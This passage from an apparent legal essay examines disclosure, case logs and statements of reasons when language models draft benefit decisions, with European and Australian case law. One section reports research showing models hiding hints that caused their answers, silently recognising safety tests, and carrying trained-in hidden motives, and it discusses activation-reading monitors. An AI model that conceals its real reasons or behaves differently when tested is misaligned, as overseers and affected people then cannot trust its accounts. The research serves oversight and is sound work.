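Much depends on whether a system makes decisions or only supports them, and for language models this distinction favours the supplier. The Italian statute of September 2025 allows AI only in support of a responsible official. If courts take that at face value, every language model in an Italian public office is a support tool, even one whose drafts officials always sign. But in a 2022 judgment that Benelli also reproduces, the regional court in Naples held that an algorithm which only assists a human decision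 can never lower the protections of the law on administrative procedure, including the duty to give reasons. Ines could rely on that judgment to demand an explanation, though probably not to obtain the code.

A supplier's rights can also leave an authority with nothing to disclose. *Public Officials and the Design of Algorithms. Lessons from the Italian Experience* (Costantino, 2020) describes XLAW, a program that several Italian police stations used to predict where crimes would occur. Its developer held all rights to the code and had lent the software to the interior ministry free of charge, so outsiders could not examine the algorithm.

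An authority has a much weaker excuse for refusing access if the applicant asks for the contents of a file instead of the code. In a case before the Consiglio di Stato (2025), two people had asked the agricultural agency ARGEA which plots a farmer had declared, what the farmer grew there and how much aid the farmer had received. The agency replied, among other things, that a centralised system assessed the aid automatically and that only the body running it could extract the data. According to Botti (2026), in *I procedimenti algoritmici e il diritto di accesso agli atti*, the court held that an authority responsible for paying the aid cannot use the unknowability of its computers as an excuse. Botti adds that the agency's claim, if true, would suggest that it had paid out money without having the facts of the case. The same reasoning should apply to an authority that says its language-model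 supplier holds the prompts.

### Nitrogen and house prices

The Dutch government used software called AERIUS in a national programme for granting permits, to calculate how much nitrogen farms, roads and factories deposit on protected nature areas. Environmental groups challenged permits for livestock farms, and in May 2017 the country's highest general administrative court, the Afdeling bestuursrechtspraak of the Raad van State, gave an interim ruling (ECLI:NL:RVS:2017:1259). The court said that when a decision rests wholly or partly on software that is a "black box" to one side, that side cannot check the basis for the decision and is at a disadvantage in court. It therefore required the ministers to publish the choices they had made and the data and assumptions they had used, completely, in good time and on their own initiative, in a form that third parties could use. The later fate of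 the nitrogen programme depended on other grounds.

The Hoge Raad, the Dutch supreme court, adopted this reasoning in August 2018 in a dispute about the official value of a house, on which municipalities base property tax (ECLI:NL:HR:2018:1316). Municipalities value houses in bulk with software that compares them with recent sales. If an owner wants to check and contest a value that an automated process wholly or partly produced, the authority must make the choices, data and assumptions behind it transparent and verifiable. This duty is narrower than the AERIUS duty in one respect. It applies only when an owner wants to check a value, so municipalities do not have to publish the details of every house.

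Neither Dutch court asked for source code. That makes sense for a valuation. An owner who learns that the model assumed a renovated kitchen can rebut the assumption with a photograph, and the code would help less. Disclosure under the Dutch rulings would also reveal the assumption in Ines's case, that people earn money in the month they receive it, provided that the authority knows it is making it. The words "wholly or partly" matter most for language models, because a Dutch authority can't escape the duty by pointing to the official who signed, whereas an Italian authority might under judgment 4857.

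### University places in France

France first dealt with disclosure by statute. Since 2016 its code on relations between the public and the administration has required any individual decision based on algorithmic processing to include a notice of that fact. On request, the authority must then explain the rules of the processing and how it applied them. Authorities must also publish online the rules of their main algorithms when they base individual decisions on them. Under an implementing decree, the person can ask how far and in what way the processing contributed to the decision, which data it used and where they came from, which parameters and weightings were applied to their case, and what operations the software carried out. The code also lets citizens request source code, subject to exceptions for matters such as state security and business secrets.

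Parcoursup is the national platform through which school-leavers apply to university. In 2018 the ministry published the source code that matches applicants with places. But universities rank the applicants first, and many used spreadsheets or similar tools that combined marks using weights that each department chose. An education statute exempted these local tools from most of the general disclosure rules to protect the secrecy of the admissions committees. Applicants could ask for the criteria used in their own case, but the student union UNEF, which wanted to know how the universities ranked everyone, had no right to that information.

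UNEF challenged the exemption, and the Conseil constitutionnel ruled in April 2020 (decision 2020-834 QPC). It relied on Article 15 of the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man, under which society may hold public officials to account. Secrecy was acceptable while the committees were at work. As Botti explains, keeping the criteria from third parties after the national procedure ended would breach the article. The Conseil therefore upheld the statute on condition that each institution afterwards publish the criteria it had used and, where relevant, how far it had used algorithms. The Conseil d'État applied this condition in UNEF's case later that year. The union got the rules in plain language and a form of notice, but had no right to the spreadsheets.

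The rulings and statutes line up as follows.

| Ruling or statute | Notice | Rules in plain language | Source code | Data and assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher transfers, Rome, 2017 | Not at issue | Already given, not enough | Yes, on request | Not at issue |
| Teacher posts, April 2019 | Not addressed | Yes | Algorithm must be knowable | Yes |
| Teacher transfers, December 2019 | Yes | Yes | Algorithm must be knowable | Yes |
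| AERIUS, 2017 | Not separately | Choices, unprompted | Not required | Yes, unprompted |
| House valuation, 2018 | Not separately | Choices, if contested | Not required | Yes, if contested |
| French administrative code | Yes | On request; main systems online | On request, with exceptions | On request |
| Parcoursup, 2020 | Extent of use, afterwards | Criteria, afterwards | Not required | Not required |

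### What a language model has instead of rules

An authority can give notice of a language model as easily as of any other software, by adding a sentence to the decision letter. Under French law, it is less clear whether a refusal is "based on" algorithmic processing if the model only summarised the file. A partial contribution probably counts, because the decree requires the authority to say how far the processing contributed.

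The other three kinds of disclosure assume that a rule exists somewhere in the system. The April 2019 judgment even required the algorithm to provide a definite solution for every possible case, including the most unlikely. Suppose that an authority gave Ines everything it could about its language model. She would receive the program that runs the model and the model's weights, the billions of numbers adjusted in training. The program is fairly short and consists mostly of instructions for multiplying tables of numbers. It contains nothing about housing and would run the same way on any other subject. The weights determine how the model responds to back pay, but an expert could not tell from them whether the model counts it when it was paid or when it was earned. Language models are a form of deep learning. Tronci (2025), in *Le nuove frontiere della trasparenza nell'amministrazione algoritmica*,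 writes that in deep learning the input and output are known with certainty, but nobody can reconstruct exactly the path between them.

A language-model caseworker has no "technical formula" that the authority could translate into a legal rule. The closest equivalent is the prompt, which may well contain the sentence "count only money earned in the three months". This is easier to read than COBOL, and an authority that publishes its standard prompt tells people more about its policy than most authorities told them about their code. But the prompt has the same weakness that TAR Lazio saw in the ministry's memorandum, because it describes what the software should do and Ines needs to know what it did in her case.

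Botti believes that unless people know exactly how an AI system was built and what data went into its training, they can never establish that it has violated their rights. That goes too far. Ines can prove the miscalculation with three payslips and the text of the law, and the training data of a general-purpose model would be of no use to her. What she needs is evidence about her own case, which is what a case log should hold:

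- the complete prompt, including any standing instructions that the authority or the supplier added and officials do not see;
- the documents as the model received them, since a scanner may have turned her letter into gibberish or cut off its second page;
- the passages that a search tool retrieved from statutes and guidance and placed in the prompt, with their dates;
- the exact model version, not just the product name;
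- the settings, such as the temperature, the number that fixes the random draw, and the length limit;
- every output, including drafts that an official discarded, and the official's changes to the one that went out.

Retrieved passages are easy to overlook in disclosure. Many systems search a collection of documents and paste the most relevant passages into the prompt, rather than relying on what the model learned in training. If the search returns last year's housing rules, the model may apply an outdated limit from them. Anyone reading the log would see this error immediately, but could not find it by examining the model's weights.

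In Dutch terms, the log covers the authority's choices and data fairly well, but covers assumptions only partly. An authority can disclose the assumptions its staff wrote into the prompt, but the model's output may also depend on others that nobody chose, for example that a covering letter matters less than a payslip. Testing the model is the only way to find these.

In its December 2019 judgment, the court required the authority to explain the tool's instructions and operations in so far as they could be reconstructed, because they depended on how people had set up or controlled the tool. An authority defending itself here could use that wording to argue that it has disclosed every human instruction and that the rest can't be reconstructed. Ines would answer that the court, in the same judgment, treated the impossibility of understanding the outcome as a defect in itself. Where the model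 decides alone, her argument seems better, because the court can hardly have meant that making a procedure more obscure could make it lawful.

### Running the file again

The value of testing a model by running it depends on how much its answers vary. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the company Thinking Machines Lab sent the same question to an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, a thousand times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All thousand answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

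The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can affect the sum. For example, a computer may calculate (10²⁰ + 0.1) − 10²⁰ as 0, because the 0.1 is rounded away, but (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 0.1 as 0.1. The order in which a server adds numbers depends on how many requests it processes together. The company rewrote the relevant operations to remove this dependence, and all thousand answers were then the same. In its speed test, the improved version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

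Different hardware can also change a model's output. Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, ran models with the random draw switched off and varied the batch size and the type and number of graphics processors. For one reasoning model, accuracy differed by up to 9 per cent and answer length by up to 9,000 tokens. A court's expert who has the right model and settings but different hardware may therefore fail to reproduce a refusal that the system did produce.

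*LLM-42* (2026), a more recent paper by Gond and colleagues, proposes a way to reduce the computation needed for reproducible answers. The model generates text in the usual fast way, then the system replays it under a fixed order of operations and redoes any tokens that differ. Only requests that need a reproducible answer require this extra computation, so an authority could use the method for decisions on claims and leave it off for help with e-mails.

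None of these experiments concerned benefit claims. The closest evidence on law comes from Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), who gave three leading models of the time 500 disputes drawn from real American cases and asked which side should win. Even at temperature zero, the models sometimes gave different answers between runs, on about a tenth to about half of the questions depending on the model. Newer models have since replaced all three, and the cases were often close, so the figures should not be read as an error rate for routine claims in 2026. They do show that the outcome can vary between runs, not only the wording.

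Suppose Ines's authority kept a full log, including the model's temperature setting of 0.7 (an invented figure), and a court appoints an expert to run her file through the model.

| Version of the file | Runs | Granted | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| As logged | 40 | 31 | 9 |
| Without the letter | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| With an added instruction to exclude money earned earlier | 40 | 39 | 1 |

Comparing the first two rows shows that the model can use the letter and that the letter affects the result. The refusal was not rare either. It occurred in nine of 40 runs (22.5 per cent), though with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 38 per cent. The third row suggests that a clearer prompt would have prevented most of the refusals. An authority could have discovered this by testing the system on old files before using it.

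The expert then reads the nine refusals. Five do not mention the back pay, three mention it but count it anyway, and one is based on savings, on which the law sets no limit. These are at least three different mistakes, whereas the rule-based system had a single wrong rule. Even with the original text, the expert can't be sure why this run went wrong when 31 others did not.

This weakens one reason courts welcomed automation. In the Naples judgment that Benelli reproduces, the court praised algorithms because the same terms always lead to the same result. If a neighbour had submitted an identical file on the same day, there is a more than three in four chance that the model would have granted the claim. The authority would then have treated two identical claims differently, for no reason anyone could name.

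If the authority set the temperature to zero and used reproducible inference, the expert would get the same refusal 40 times out of 40, but this would not show that the refusal followed a rule the authority could defend. Reproducing the refusal would confirm that the log is complete and that nobody altered the text afterwards, and it would let the expert test the effect of one change at a time. If the model granted the claim when the expert put the payslips in a different order, the refusal followed no such rule, since no law makes a housing supplement depend on the order of the attachments.

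### Retired versions and secret models

The Bari teachers received their posts in the autumn of 2015. The Consiglio di Stato heard their appeal in December 2018 and gave judgment in April 2019. Providers of hosted language models often withdraw a version within a year or two of its release, so a model that decided a claim in 2026 may well be unavailable by the time an appeal court considers it. The expert could still test the successor, but that would be a different model from the one that decided the claim.

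An authority can avoid some of this by insisting on a dated version of the model instead of whichever one the supplier currently offers under the product's name. It can also use an open-weight model and archive a copy along with the software that runs it, although it will need suitable machines to run it later. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. That makes a later test possible in principle, but it does not give an authority, let alone a claimant, the right to have an old model run again.

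The log can also disappear. The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the automatically generated logs for at least six months, unless other law requires something else. Six months is long enough for most people to lodge an objection, but the teachers' case took three and a half years. An authority that wants to be able to defend its decisions should keep the log until nobody can challenge the decision. Because the log contains income details and perhaps medical records, the authority should also strictly control who can open it.

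If the model is no longer available, a surviving log may be enough for Ines. She needs no further test if the log shows that her letter never reached the model or that the prompt contained an outdated rule. Without the model, she mainly loses the chance to measure how often it made the mistake, which matters more to a union or a tenants' association that suspects a pattern than to someone with a single claim.

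The TAR Lazio ruling on secrecy is less helpful against the supplier of a general-purpose model than it first appears. The ministry had commissioned the software specifically for transfers and held a copy, and HPE Services had not itself objected to disclosure. An authority that sends prompts to an American company's servers has never held the model's weights, and the company would certainly object to releasing them.

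In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled in a case about the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet (C-203/22) that a company invoking trade secrets to withhold information about an automated decision must submit the information to a court or the data protection authority. That body then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. This works well for a credit formula, but a judge who received a language model's weights in confidence would understand the decision no better than Ines does.

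The authority's own prompt, retrieved documents and settings are not the supplier's secrets, and an authority that agreed to treat them as such would be at fault. The supplier's hidden standing instructions are a harder case, because they may affect the result and the supplier may have a real interest in keeping them from competitors. The Luxembourg procedure could help here, since a judge can read instructions written in ordinary language. Access to the running model is more useful than a copy of its weights. An authority can secure this access in the purchase contract by requiring the supplier to keep each version available for a fixed period and to let a court's expert run logged cases on it. Without such a term, the authority will have to ask for access during a lawsuit, when the supplier has little reason to agree.

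## Reasons for the individual decision

Ines will read her refusal letter long before any expert reruns her file, and she may have little other information when she decides whether to object. The letter should contain a statement of reasons, meaning the legal and factual grounds for the decision. But "reasons" can mean either the grounds that support a decision or the facts that caused it. These are usually the same when a careful official decides a claim and writes the letter, but they can easily differ when a language model does.

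A justification is a set of grounds that support the result in law. "Your average income was €1,510 and the limit is €1,500" is an attempted justification that Ines can check against her payslips and the statute. It fails because the law excludes the back pay, and it would fail whoever had written it.

A faithful explanation names what caused the output. A fact caused the refusal if removing it from the file, with everything else unchanged, would make the refusal disappear. If the model draws its words at random, it is enough that removing the fact would make the refusal clearly less likely.

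The rule-based system and the risk score both allow a faithful explanation (the condition Ines did not meet, or the irregular hours that raised her score), but neither explanation justifies refusing her. A language model can write a justification for almost any result, but a reader cannot tell from the text whether the stated grounds caused that result.

### What the duty to give reasons demands

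Under Article 3 of Italy's 1990 law on administrative procedure, an authority must state the facts and legal grounds that "determined" its decision. Read literally, this requires a faithful explanation. In practice, Italian courts mostly check whether the stated grounds support the result and match the case file. They look further when something seems wrong, such as a contradiction or unequal treatment of similar claimants.

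If a legal system requires only a good justification for a decision, an authority should be able to supply one at any time, so how courts treat reasons offered late can show whether the law requires more. In *Case 2*, Zußner and Wang (2026) and contributors on nine other legal systems apply their law to the same invented refusal. An AI program advises against giving a Ms Tramp a licence for a newspaper kiosk, and the authority tells her only that a licence would be contrary to the public interest. The Italian contributor thinks the authority could explain itself in a later note, but the note would not prevent a court from annulling the refusal, especially if it gave different reasons from those that had led to the automated decision. The actual reasons for a decision therefore still matter in Italian law, at least once someone has discovered them.

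Dutch law places more weight on justification. Article 3:46 of the General Administrative Law Act requires a decision to rest on proper reasons, but a court can pause the case to give the authority time to supply them. If those reasons are good enough, the court can annul the refusal but leave its consequences in place, so Ms Tramp would still have no licence.

The Dutch rulings on software provide something closer to a faithful explanation. In a second AERIUS judgment, in July 2018, the Afdeling bestuursrechtspraak distinguished the data an authority enters for a particular decision from the standard data the software uses for everyone. According to the Dutch contributors to Zußner and Wang, the authority must disclose the case-specific data without being asked, but a party who needs the standard data must request them in time. Ines's payslips and letter are clearly case-specific. The instructions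 the authority puts into every prompt probably count as standard data, so she would have to request them.

In France, an authority that refuses a benefit must state in writing the considerations of law and fact on which the refusal is based. If the decision is fully automated, the authority must also explain it in detail. French lawyers distinguish the *motivation*, which is the written statement of reasons, from the *motifs*, the grounds on which the authority acted. A decision can therefore be unlawful even if its *motivation* is flawless. Since a Conseil d'État ruling of 2004, *Hallal*, an authority may ask the court to substitute a new ground for a bad one. The court must be satisfied, among other things, that the authority would have made the same decision on the new ground alone. Judges normally decide this from the file and their experience of how officials behave. If a language model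 made the decision and there is a full case log, an expert could test it.

The High Court of Australia held in *Osmond* (1986) that there is no general common-law duty to give reasons. But a 1977 statute lets people affected by many federal decisions request a statement of the findings of fact, the evidence for them and the reasons. In *Wingfoot* (2013), the High Court held that a Victorian medical panel's statement had to explain the "actual path of reasoning" that led to its opinion. This standard requires a faithful explanation, which is hard to give if a model did the reasoning. If the authority asks the model for such a statement a month later, the model writes a new text from the file and the old letter.

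Germany is a useful comparison because its rule on late reasons is explicit. According to the German contributors to Zußner and Wang, an authority that gave no reasons may supply them later, but they must be the "true" reasons, meaning the considerations it had when it made the decision. If the law allowed a self-learning program to decide such a case, the authority would have to investigate why the program reached its result. If the authority could not explain the result because the program was opaque, the contributors expect a court to forbid it to use the program for the new decision.

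### The procedure "actually applied"

EU data protection law also requires a faithful explanation when a decision is fully automated. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), a Court of Justice of the European Union ruling on trade secrets, concerned a woman whom a mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract. An automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. When she asked how it had reached this rating, the company told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting" and sent her a score that showed very good credit. The explanation was easy to understand, but it did not match the poor rating.

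An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the woman the company had scored should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value she was given for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the company would also have to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

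The Court of Justice of the European Union answered more generally that the GDPR gives a person a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must show which of their data the system used. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because most people could not understand either. A company must give this explanation even if its system is complex. If the score sent to the woman differed from the one that had counted against her, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it had arrived at the latter.

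The judges added that, for a credit profile, it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result. This is a legal version of the "what would have happened without it" test. An authority with a logged language model could meet it by giving Ines the results of the runs with and without her letter. It would be unusual for a refusal to include the sentence "In 31 of 40 runs the system would have granted your claim", but it would be honest and she would understand it.

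A model's own account of its decision is less helpful. It is usually concise and intelligible, but the inadequate "equal weighting" explanation was too. The prompt would not be enough either, since it shows only what the authority wanted. The right covers only decisions that fall under Article 22. Ines has to rely on other law if an official genuinely decided her claim after reading a draft.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

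Article 86 of the EU's AI Act partly fills that gap. It covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of" the output of a high-risk system, even if a person signed them. Anyone significantly and adversely affected by such a decision can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Explaining the system's role means saying, at least in outline, what caused the decision, but an authority could probably describe the main elements by restating its justification.

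The right applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including assessing eligibility for essential public benefits. A housing supplement should qualify, but a kiosk licence probably does not, which is why the EU contributor to Zußner and Wang doubts that Ms Tramp could use the article. The Act also exempts some systems that only perform a preparatory task, and an authority might argue that this exemption covers a model that summarises files.

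Under the Act's general timetable, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. But amendments agreed that year postpone the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, and most of the duties attached to them, until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, so a claimant can argue that the right is already in force and that Annex III already lists the system. The authority can reply that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. Until a court settles this, December 2027 is the safer date to rely on.

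### Better letters at no cost

A language model can write a full page of reasons in seconds, in any tone or language. Paul Daly, a Canadian administrative lawyer, thinks this could improve administration. In *You Couldn't Make it Up*, a May 2026 post on his blog Administrative Law Matters, he repeats an argument from his earlier work on tribunals that generative AI could help provide reasons that are more justified, transparent and intelligible than a human could manage alone. Canadian courts use these same qualities to judge whether a decision is reasonable, so reasons written with AI would presumably do better in court as well.

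This has considerable advantages for claimants. An official with forty claims to finish by Friday will paste in a stock paragraph telling Ines that her income "exceeds the applicable limit". A model can list the three payslips, show the sum and respond to her letter about the back pay. If it has made a mistake, she can point to the line that contains it. The official may even notice the mistake first, because wording as specific as "we counted the €300 in the month you received it" may prompt them to check the law. A justification that a claimant can challenge is therefore more useful to her than a vague one, even if it isn't faithful.

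The argument against relying on reasons written by a language model is that even good ones do not show that anyone tested the result against them. Judges sometimes change their minds because the judgment they had planned "won't write", meaning that they cannot find respectable grounds for the result they favoured. A model rarely has this difficulty. It will write equally good reasons for refusing or granting the same application, whichever an official asks for.

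Reasons written by a language model also remove the signs that lawyers look for. In *Yusuf* (2001), the Australian High Court accepted that if a tribunal's statement of reasons leaves out a matter, a court may infer that the tribunal did not consider it important. This inference is reasonable because people tend to write about what they thought about. A model can mention every document in the file without giving any of them weight, so the court has no omission to draw an inference from.

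Daly also warns that a lazy decision-maker may let the model decide. His post was prompted by a Québec arbitration award that relied on legal authorities that did not exist. But a letter can hide the real grounds even when nobody is lazy. Suppose an official reads the whole file, decides against Ines and types "refuse, no good excuse for the delay". The model expands this into five paragraphs and adds two grounds that never occurred to the official. The letter then misreports the reasons for a decision that a human made.

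An official could prevent this by writing down the outcome and the main grounds before asking for a draft. This would take a few minutes and give the authority a dated note to compare with the letter. Daly's proposal seems sound if officials take this step. Otherwise, the letters improve but reveal much less than they used to about the authority's decisions.

### Officials rationalise too

Defenders of model-written reasons can reply that people don't know their own reasons either. In an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings that were in fact identical. Forty per cent chose the pair on the far right and 12 per cent the pair on the far left, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost all denied that it had influenced them when asked.

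Spamann and Klöhn (2016) found something similar when they gave 32 American federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal in a war crimes case. They varied whether the precedent the judges received favoured the defendant and, though it had no legal relevance, whether the defendant was sympathetic. The defendant's character had a large effect on the outcome and the precedent had no detectable effect, but the judges' written reasons did not reflect this.

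So it would be unreasonable to demand that a model identify the causes of its output better than a federal judge can identify the causes of a ruling. But a model's letter still isn't good evidence of how it reached a result, and the reply leaves out two differences between models and officials. First, a court can question an official about what he remembers, whereas a model has no memory of the decision. In *Pintarich*, the tax official Ian Celantano gave evidence about what he had and had not decided, and it contradicted the letter his office had sent. Second, officials differ in their prejudices, so a claimant who meets an unsympathetic one may do better on review with another. An authority that uses one model for every claim applies the same hidden preference to all of them.

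Another difference is that language models are much easier to test than officials. Spamann and Klöhn needed separate groups of judges because nobody can make a judge forget a case and decide it again with one fact changed. Running that test on a language model takes a few minutes. If officials and models both give unreliable accounts of how they decide, a court should rely less on those accounts and more on tests.

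### Planting the cause

To test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful, researchers need to know what actually caused its answer, and the simplest way is to plant a cause. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave two such models multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and once with one. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer, and another placed the answer in hidden data accompanying the question. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch, and the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint.

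Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Both did so less often on harder questions. Explanations that left out the hint were also longer. Claude's averaged about 2,060 tokens, compared with about 1,440 for those that mentioned it, because the model often constructed an elaborate argument for the hinted answer. A claimant's lawyer should therefore not assume that a detailed explanation is a candid one.

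Planted hints are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for the problem in ordinary questions. They asked models whether X was larger or later than Y, and separately whether Y was larger or later than X. Some models answered yes to both and invented a different argument each time. GPT-4o-mini showed this kind of pattern in 13 per cent of question pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in only 0.04 per cent when it reasoned first. Claude 3.7 Sonnet looks very reliable in this experiment but unreliable in the one with planted hints. A likely reason is that good reasoning removes contradictions about simple facts, whereas a model can follow a hint without contradicting itself.

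Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in July 2025 that when a model cannot solve a problem without writing out the steps, its answer depends on those steps, and it becomes hard for the model to hide what it is doing. This is reassuring for complicated cases, but less so for averaging three payslips or forming an overall impression of a claimant, both of which are easy for a current model.

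Models can also do a growing range of tasks without writing out their reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less informative to monitors than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) argues that developers should not sacrifice people's ability to scrutinise systems for the sake of capability. But a benefits agency buys what is on the market, and the newest models' written reasoning may reveal the least.

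The letter to Ines is less direct evidence of what caused the decision than the chain of thought, because the model writes it afterwards and for a different reader. Suppliers also often show customers only a summary of the chain of thought. It may help a little if the authority's prompt tells the model to state its findings before its decision, so that the findings can still influence the decision. A model that begins with "we refuse your claim" has to produce reasons to fit. Putting findings first doesn't guarantee that the stated reasons are the real ones, since the models in the hint experiments also reasoned before they answered.

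### Translating activity inside the model

If the written reasoning is unreliable, an expert might look for the cause inside the model. As a language model processes a text, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, that represent what it has picked up so far. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for tracing how such internal steps lead to an answer. When Claude added 36 and 59, one route inside the model estimated the approximate size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. But when asked how it had done the sum, Claude described the school method of carrying the one. The tracing method captured only a fraction of the computation, and researchers needed a few hours to understand the results for a prompt of a few dozen words, whereas Ines's file has forty pages.

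*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that produces text anyone can read. The method uses two copies of the model being studied. One copy receives an activation *h* and learns to describe it in words. The other receives only the description and learns to rebuild the activation, giving *h′*. The copies are trained together to make *h′* as close as possible to *h*. If the description omits something important, the second copy cannot rebuild the activation accurately, so training should make the descriptions more informative, and in the researchers' tests it did.

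Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used this method to compare what Claude wrote with what its activations appeared to contain. In one safety test that gave Claude the chance to delete files, the descriptions of its activations contained signs 16 per cent of the time that it had recognised the situation as a test. Claude never mentioned this in its text. The figure was 26 per cent on a set of programming problems and below 1 per cent in real conversations. In another experiment, an automated auditor looked for a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. It succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with the new method and in under 3 per cent with other tools.

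These results show that relevant information can be missing from a model's stated reasoning and still be recoverable, but they don't yet give a court what it needs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the training rewards a description only for being useful to the second copy, not explicitly for being faithful. Anthropic reports that descriptions sometimes include details that aren't in the original text. A reader can catch such an error by checking the file, but has no similar check for a claim about the model's reasoning. The researchers therefore look for themes that recur across many descriptions and try to confirm them by other means. The method is weakest for a single claim in a single case, which is what Ines's lawyer would be asking about.

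Using the tool also takes a lot of compute, because it generates hundreds of tokens for each activation. Reading one activation for every token of a 20,000-token file, at 300 tokens each, would produce six million tokens of description. The expert would also need access to the activations, which an authority that rents a model from a supplier does not have.

In the December 2026 update, Lindsey explains that Anthropic's team has shifted from trying to account for everything a model does, which has proved difficult, to tools that can help with safety soon. Tools that translate activations into text are among the more promising. Anthropic already uses such tools in the monitors it runs on its models, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. If the company that built the model won't rely on them alone to catch dangerous behaviour, a judge should be reluctant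 to base a finding about a housing claim on them. They could still be useful for suggesting what to test.

### A refusal with nothing wrong in it

Suppose that Ines has finally received her supplement, from 1 March, when she applied. She asks for payment from 1 January. The law allows earlier payment if a claimant "could not reasonably have applied sooner", which leaves room for judgement. A model assesses the request and drafts this letter, and an official signs it:

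> You asked us to pay your housing supplement from 1 January. We can do this if you could not reasonably have applied before 1 March. You told us you were ill in January, and you sent a doctor's note for 8 to 19 January. We accept that you could not have applied on those days. But your employer's records show that you worked your normal shifts from 22 January. The online form was available throughout, and you have not told us of anything that stopped you from using it in February. We have therefore decided not to pay the supplement for January and February. You can object to this decision within six weeks.

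The letter states the rule and the evidence, and it answers her argument. Every fact in it is true. Another official might have been more generous to a first-time claimant who had been ill, but a court that reviews only lawfulness could hardly call this refusal unreasonable. The letter would probably satisfy the duty to give reasons in all four countries.

The prompt also contained Ines's contact history, including a 2024 entry that read "Claimant lodged a complaint about a colleague." The complaint is irrelevant to whether she could have applied sooner. An expert with access to the log reruns the file and gets these results, which are invented for illustration:

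| Version of the file | Runs | Refused | Granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| As logged | 40 | 28 | 12 |
| Without the line about the complaint | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| With that line replaced by one about a new phone number | 40 | 11 | 29 |

The complaint raised the refusal rate from 25 to 70 per cent. The third row shows that this was not simply the effect of adding a line to the contact history. None of the 28 refusals in the first row mentions the complaint.

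This doesn't prove that the complaint caused Ines's refusal, since the model sometimes refuses without it, but it lets the expert estimate a minimum probability. Out of 100 identical files, about 70 end in refusal with the complaint and 25 without it. Even if all 25 are among the 70, the other 45 were refused only because of the complaint, and 45 out of 70 is 64 per cent. With so few runs, this minimum could plausibly be anywhere from about 37 to 80 per cent. A court that wanted to know whether the complaint more likely than not caused the refusal should ask for several hundred more runs, which would cost very little.

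No court would notice the error from the letter alone, but in some proceedings that wouldn't matter. A French judge who can decide a claimant's entitlement directly would ask whether Ines could have applied in February, and wouldn't need to know why the authority refused. A Dutch official who reconsiders the whole decision after an objection can also correct the error without discovering its cause, as long as the same model doesn't draft the new ruling from the same contact history.

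The hidden cause matters most where the court leaves the judgement to the authority and reviews only how the authority exercised it. Holding a complaint against a claimant would be unlawful in all four countries, but she normally has to produce some evidence that it happened. In Italy she could argue from the December 2019 judgment that the authority must prove its software follows the law, and ask the court to order the test. In Australia she could request a statement of reasons, but if the authority had the model write it, it would probably be a longer version of the letter she already had.

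Courts sometimes look behind well-written reasons when other evidence gives them cause. In *Carrascalao* (2017), the Full Federal Court of Australia set aside two visa cancellations because the minister had spent at most 43 minutes on both, too little time to consider the material properly. In Ines's case, the evidence could be a discarded draft in the log that mentions the complaint, or a tenants' association's discovery of how often people with complaints on file are refused. Without such evidence, her lawyer would see one irrelevant line in forty pages and have no particular reason to test it.

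The authority can prevent this problem more easily than Ines can prove it. The model needed only the application, the doctor's note and the shift records to decide this request. If the authority had left the contact history out of the prompt, the complaint could not have affected the result, and the log would have shown that the model never received it.

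## Control over a system that can change its own rules

Leaving the contact history out of the prompt protects Ines only while the rest of the system stays as the authority tested it. If the supplier replaces the model, or the system starts reusing notes from earlier cases, the authority no longer knows exactly what it is running. French law addresses this problem more directly than the law of the other three countries. Under it, an authority that lets software decide alone must control the processing and any changes to it. In 2018 the Conseil constitutionnel held that this duty limits the use of algorithms that revise their own rules.

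### The senators' challenge

France banned fully automated administrative decisions in 1978. *Algorithmes, systèmes d'IA et services publics* (2024), a report by the Défenseur des droits, the country's rights ombudsman, quotes a Senate committee of the time that feared computers would lead to automatic treatment of cases that called for nuance. Forty years later, the government wanted to relax the ban. In its impact assessment, it argued that nobody needs a human to calculate income tax, and it also mentioned the fight against fraud.

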